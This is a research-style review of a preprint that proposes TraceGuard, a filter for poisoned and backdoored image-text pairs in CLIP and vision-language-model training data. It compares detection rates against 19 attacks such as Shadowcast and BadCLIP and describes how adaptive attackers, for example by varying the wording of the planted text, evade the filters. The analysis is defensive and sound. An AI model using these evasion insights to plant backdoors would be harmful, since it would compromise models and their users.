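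The preprint gives neither the encoder nor the cut-off of the CLIP-score filter, but the published rates suggest that it drops the lowest-scoring 5 per cent of pairs. On the BadCLIP++ attack, TraceGuard removed 5.00 per cent of all pairs, including every poisoned pair and 4.72 per cent of the clean ones, so poison must have made up about 0.3 per cent of the data. At that share, the CLIP-score filter, which removed 26.33 per cent of the poisoned pairs and 4.94 per cent of the clean ones, also removed 5.00 per cent of the data. Across the 19 datasets, the CLIP-score filter removed between 3.52 and 5.18 per cent of clean pairs.

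This filter is much looser than LAION's or DataComp's. A curator might use one like it on a small dataset that is already fairly clean, and Hsieh and colleagues also dropped 5 per cent of their generated captions. A stricter filter would have removed more poisoned pairs, but also many more clean ones.

### Six attacks caught, thirteen missed

| Attack | Poisoned data | Poison recall | Clean false-positive rate |
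|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Poisoning | CLIP training | 100.00% | 4.82% |
| MM-Poison | CLIP training | 99.68% | 4.74% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP training | 97.73% | 3.60% |
| Patch Backdoor | CLIP training | 97.40% | 4.55% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | CLIP training | 93.67% | 4.12% |
| BadCLIP++ | CLIP training | 26.33% | 4.94% |
| C² Attack | CLIP training | 1.08% | 5.07% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Image search | 9.11% | 4.82% |
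| VL-Trojan | VLM fine-tuning | 96.55% | 4.58% |
| BadSem | VLM fine-tuning | 13.20% | 4.67% |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | VLM fine-tuning | 7.85% | 4.90% |
| CBV | VLM fine-tuning | 7.60% | 4.91% |
| TrojVLM | VLM fine-tuning | 6.64% | 3.52% |
| BadMLLM | VLM fine-tuning | 6.48% | 4.43% |
| TokenSwap | VLM fine-tuning | 6.27% | 3.87% |
| Shadowcast | VLM fine-tuning | 0.00% | 5.18% |
| MP-Nav | VLM fine-tuning | 0.00% | 5.09% |
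| PoisonedEncoder | Image encoder | 18.20% | 3.72% |
| CorruptEncoder | Image encoder | 6.46% | 4.88% |
| Mean | | 36.54% | 4.55% |

The mean recall of 36.54 per cent is misleading for all of these attacks, because the filter caught an average of 97.5 per cent of the poison in its six successes and 8.4 per cent in the other thirteen cases. The lower figure is not much more than the 5 per cent that random removal would catch.

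The attacks differ mainly in whether the text contradicts the image. Carlini and Terzis's two attacks, Patch Backdoor and Targeted Poisoning, use dirty-label pairs, in which it does. So does MM-Poison, the attack on captions about sheep described earlier.

At the other extreme are Shadowcast, which pairs slightly altered photographs with accurate descriptions, and MP-Nav, a 2025 method that strengthens such attacks by choosing which concepts to confuse and which examples to poison. MP-Nav's recall figures are all multiples of 5 per cent, which suggests that the dataset held about 20 poisoned examples. The attack still succeeded 94 per cent of the time.

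Several attacks lie between these extremes, because a poisoned text can be wrong in only a few words. BadSem aims for a semantic mismatch between picture and text, but the filter caught only 13.20 per cent of its poison. TokenSwap targets a model's understanding of how the parts of a scene relate. If its captions name the right objects in the wrong roles, CLIP would probably miss the error, since it largely ignores word order. VL-Trojan is the only fine-tuning attack the filter caught, perhaps because its planted answers have little to do with the picture.

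Some of the detection rates are also low because the filter removed far less data than was poisoned. Half of the TokenSwap dataset was poisoned, so a filter that removes 5 per cent of the data could catch at most 10 per cent of the poison, and this one caught 6.27 per cent. About 62 per cent of the examples it removed were poisoned, somewhat better than the 50 per cent expected from random removal. The TrojVLM figures are consistent with a similar share of poison.

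The BadCLIP results are harder to interpret. The filter caught 97.73 per cent of the attack's poison, yet in a separate experiment Li and colleagues found that the CLIP score barely distinguished BadCLIP's poison from clean pairs. A cut-off that removed 5 per cent of the clean pairs would have caught 2 per cent of the poison. They don't explain the discrepancy. In the models they trained, filtering by CLIP score cut BadCLIP's success rate by 69.54 percentage points, which supports the higher figure.

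### What happened after training

Recall alone is an unreliable guide to protection. The CLIP-score filter reduced the success rate of Targeted Poisoning by 100 percentage points and VL-Trojan by 96.14, but Shadowcast by 0.17 and BadCLIP++ by 4.60. These results match the recall figures, but others don't.

The filter removed only 18.20 per cent of PoisonedEncoder's poison, but the attack's success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero. On Text-Guided Backdoor, it removed 9.11 per cent of the poison and the success rate fell by 47.67 points. The second drop may be partly luck, since this attack's success varies a lot between training runs. When Li and colleagues removed random examples instead, the success rate averaged 28 per cent over three runs, with a standard deviation of 22.

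ToxicTextCLIP shows that a few missed poisoned pairs can be enough for an attack to succeed. The CLIP-score filter caught 93.67 per cent of the poisoned pairs and cut the attack's success rate by about 46 percentage points. TraceGuard caught 91.33 per cent, but the attack worked as well as before. The recall figures fit a total of 900 poisoned pairs, so TraceGuard would have missed 78. When Li and colleagues trained a model on all the clean data plus the missed pairs, the attack succeeded 79 per cent of the time, compared with 1.55 per cent when no poisoned pairs were left.

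### Why Shadowcast did better than chance

The CLIP-score filter caught none of the Shadowcast poison while removing 5.18 per cent of the clean examples. The Shadowcast recall figures are all whole percentages, which suggests there were 100 poisoned examples. Removing 5 per cent of the data at random would catch about five of them on average and would catch none only about 0.6 per cent of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The filter also caught none of the 20 or so MP-Nav examples, but random removal would do the same about 36 per cent of the time, so that result is much weaker evidence.

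In the separate experiment, Li and colleagues also measured how far the scores of successful poison had shifted from those of clean data. The unit is the *interquartile range*, the width of the middle half of the clean scores. For Shadowcast, the median shifted by 0.55 of this range. They count a shift towards the suspicious end as positive, and for a CLIP score that should be the low end. If so, the typical Shadowcast pair scored lower than the typical clean pair, yet a cut-off that removed 5 per cent of the clean pairs would have caught only 2 per cent of the poison.

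The two findings are compatible because the filter removes only the very lowest scores. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve of the same width, a shift of 0.55 would have put about 18 per cent of the poisoned pairs below the cut-off. Only 2 per cent fell below it, so few poisoned pairs had very low scores. The average distance between the two sets of scores was also only 0.21, so the poisoned pairs' scores cannot all have simply shifted down by 0.55.

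The way an attacker makes the poison probably explains this. Every Shadowcast caption clearly names the main subject, whereas some clean descriptions are probably poor and others score low only because they are long. A filter that removes the worst matches will then find most of them among the clean examples. (If the sign of the shift runs the other way, the poison scored higher than the clean data, and the zero needs no further explanation.)

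At a rate of 5.18 per cent, the filter would remove about 181 of the 3,500 clean examples in Xu and colleagues' experiments. If the data also contains 100 poisoned examples and the filter catches none of them, the poisoned share rises from 2.78 to 2.92 per cent.

A stricter cut-off might help if poisoned examples score a little low. Dropping the lower-scoring half of the data should then remove more than half of the poisoned examples, leaving fewer than 50. But that would also discard about half of the clean data, and 30 poisoned examples can be enough for Shadowcast's label attacks.

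### Asking questions about the picture

A curator can have a model answer questions about the picture instead of comparing two vectors. *VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this for images with class labels. For the label "airplane", a language model writes questions such as whether the object is designed to fly. A vision-language model answers them from the picture, and the filter drops the image if fewer than half of the answers fit the label. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it caught 99.91 per cent of the relabelled backdoor images and wrongly removed 2.75 per cent of the clean ones. Zhu and colleagues warn that the method is unsuitable for clean-label attacks, because it relies on a mismatch between picture and label.

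In Li and colleagues' tests, VDC did much better than the CLIP score on BadCLIP++, catching 89.67 per cent of the poison, but it also removed 31.03 per cent of the clean pairs. On Shadowcast it caught 14 per cent of the poison and removed 23.41 per cent of the clean pairs, so it too did worse than chance. VDC was designed for class labels, and its high false-positive rates may come from applying it to captions and dialogues, which often mention things that can't be confirmed from a picture.

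### Looking for isolated images

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, ignore the match between image and text. They train a CLIP model on the suspect data and look at where each image's embedding lies. Images with the same trigger end up close together and far from everything else. When poison is rare, a random batch contains only one or two such images, and their nearest neighbours are distant clean images. The filter, which Li and colleagues call Detect-CLIP, measures this with a ratio:

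outlier score = average over the k nearest neighbours of (distance from the image to its k-th neighbour / distance from the neighbour to its own k-th neighbour)

Suppose an image is 0.6 away from its 16th-nearest neighbour, while each of its 16 nearest neighbours is 0.2 away from its own 16th-nearest neighbour. The image's score is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, whereas an ordinary image scores about 1.

With a ResNet-50 encoder, a poisoned image with a patch scored higher than a clean one 99.86 per cent of the time. For clean-label poison, where the patch appears only on images whose captions already name the target, the figure was 97.10 per cent. With a ViT-B/16 encoder, that figure fell to about 71 per cent, although the attack worked only 19 per cent of the time on that model. Removing the highest-scoring 10 per cent of the data cut the success rate of most attacks below 1 per cent.

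Huang and colleagues also found that repetition in CC3M, a public set of captioned web images, had created an accidental backdoor. Similar pictures of a birthday cake appeared 798 times with the same caption. A CLIP-score filter would probably have passed these pairs, because the caption described the pictures correctly. A pattern that they recovered from the trained model made it misclassify 92 per cent of ImageNet test images.

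Li and colleagues' version of Detect-CLIP caught 4.80 per cent of the Patch Backdoor poison and removed nothing on Targeted Poisoning, although Huang and colleagues had reported almost perfect separation for both attacks. The datasets differed in size, with about 100,000 pairs against 2.3 million, and the method depends on a model trained on the suspect data. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference in results, so their comparison is weak evidence against Detect-CLIP.

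Detect-CLIP caught half of the Shadowcast poison examples, far more than the CLIP score or VDC. But the 50 or so that remained were enough to make the attack on the trained model as effective as before.

### Comparing a pair with its neighbours

Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues (2025), in *LEMON*, keep the CLIP score and add two comparisons with other pairs in the dataset:

suspicion = (1 − CLIP score) + β × (distance between the caption and the captions of similar images) + γ × (distance between the image and the images of similar captions)

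If a photograph of a train has a caption about a plane, both added terms are large, because similar photographs have captions about trains and similar captions come with photographs of planes. The weights β and γ set how much the neighbours count, and if both are zero the formula is the ordinary CLIP-score filter. The full version also gives less weight to neighbours that are far away or look mislabelled themselves. Zhang and colleagues built LEMON to find accidental mistakes in captions and labels rather than deliberate poisoning.

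Li and colleagues cite LEMON but do not include it in their comparison. Two of TraceGuard's measurements resemble LEMON's neighbour terms, so they give a rough idea of how LEMON might do. With a cut-off that removes 5 per cent of the clean data, the two measurements used separately would catch 17 and 6 per cent of the Shadowcast poison, and 35 and 80 per cent of the MP-Nav poison.

### TraceGuard: what the poisoned examples share

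TraceGuard starts from the observation that a few poisoned examples can change a model only if they push it in the same direction. Li and colleagues express this as an approximate formula, in which the effect of a shared pattern on the model is

effect = share of the poison that carries the pattern × average push towards the attacker's goal per example

An attacker can make every pair look plausible, but reducing either factor weakens the attack unless the other grows. The defender can't compute the push, which would require training the model and knowing the attacker's goal. TraceGuard therefore looks for signs that a shared pattern should leave in the dataset:

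1. Encode every image and text with CLIP's ViT-B/32 and find each example's ten nearest neighbours, once by image and once by text.
2. Measure six things for each example. Four of them compare its image neighbours with its text neighbours. The other two check how often a phrase in its text recurs in the dataset, and whether deleting a phrase makes the text fit similar images better.
3. Combine these measurements into five rankings, and count how many of them place each example in the top 10 per cent.
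4. Choose the ranking whose top examples also rank high in the others, and cut it where that agreement falls off.
5. Look for a phrase that many of the suspects share but that is uncommon elsewhere, and consider removing every example that contains it. If there isn't one, look for a small group whose measurements stand far above the rest.
6. Remove the group of suspects that stands out most clearly from the remaining data.

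The most useful measurement for Shadowcast compares where two routes from an example end. One route moves to neighbours by image and then by text, and the other by text and then by image. The endpoints differ if images and texts group the examples differently. Used alone, with 5 per cent of clean examples wrongly flagged, this measurement would catch 90 per cent of the Shadowcast poison.

| Filter | Mean recall | Mean clean false-positive rate | Recall on Shadowcast | Recall on MP-Nav | Recall on BadCLIP++ |
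|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 36.54% | 4.55% | 0% | 0% | 26.33% |
| VDC | 46.90% | 23.04% | 14% | 0% | 89.67% |
| Detect-CLIP | 7.41% | 3.76% | 50% | 10% | 6.33% |
| TraceGuard | 98.44% | 5.38% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

TraceGuard's recall never fell below 90 per cent. On Shadowcast, it cut the attack's success rate from 97.17 to 0.17 per cent. Accuracy on the clean task also fell, from 90.17 to 72.00 per cent, apparently because the poisoned examples had been helping with that task, not because TraceGuard removed some clean examples by mistake. When Li and colleagues removed only the poisoned examples, accuracy fell further, to 69.50 per cent. The poisoned examples may have helped because each also paired a picture with an accurate text.

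### Where TraceGuard fails

Li and colleagues also tested TraceGuard against an attacker who knows exactly how it works. When the attacker reworded the planted text in BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav, TraceGuard still caught all the poisoned pairs. Changing the images as well hid most of the BadCLIP++ poison in some versions, but the attack then succeeded only about 8 per cent of the time even without a filter. This supports the idea that hiding the shared pattern weakens the attack, but Text-Guided Backdoor is a counterexample. Using two different wordings in that attack cut TraceGuard's recall from 100 to 12.67 per cent without weakening the attack. Its success rate after filtering rose from 1.55 to 16.49 per cent.

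The filter can also miss poison when there is little of it. Li and colleagues built new versions of the BadCLIP++ dataset with different amounts of poison. At all four rates they tried between zero and 5 per cent, TraceGuard removed a tenth of the data and caught none of the poison. This seems inconsistent with the main test, in which it caught all the BadCLIP++ poison at a rate of about 0.3 per cent. Changing which examples the dataset contained was apparently enough to reduce recall from 100 per cent to zero. More poison doesn't always make detection easier. For Concept-Guided Backdoor, recall was 100 per cent when a tenth of the data was poisoned and 3.38 per cent when a fifth was.

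TraceGuard also removes clean data. It dropped between 5 and 10 per cent of three datasets that contained no poison, and 20 per cent of a mixture from four sources. Clean data can resemble an attack because it also contains repeated phrases and subjects. The losses in the mixture were uneven across sources. TraceGuard removed 41 per cent of the CC3M pairs in the mixture, compared with 5 per cent when it filtered CC3M alone. Most curators combine several sources, so they could lose much of one of them even without an attack.

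The choice of encoder matters most for anyone who wants to use the method. Li and colleagues repeated the 19 tests with four other encoders, with all other settings unchanged. The table shows the averages of their published figures, with the default encoder in the first row.

| Encoder | Mean recall | Mean clean false-positive rate | Recall on Shadowcast | Recall on MP-Nav |
|---|---|---|---|---|
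| CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | 98.4% | 5.4% | 100% | 100% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 72.4% | 6.4% | 3% | 0% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 67.4% | 5.3% | 2% | 0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 63.3% | 12.7% | 100% | 100% |
| SigLIP Base | 28.1% | 9.1% | 100% | 0% |

With SigLIP, TraceGuard caught less poison on average than the plain CLIP-score filter and removed about twice as much clean data. OpenCLIP had perfect recall on Shadowcast and MP-Nav but removed about half the clean examples in each dataset. The mean of 98.4 per cent therefore depends heavily on one encoder, and a curator can't tell in advance which encoder will expose an unknown attack. Li and colleagues plan to release their code once the paper is accepted, which would let others check the encoder results and the baselines.
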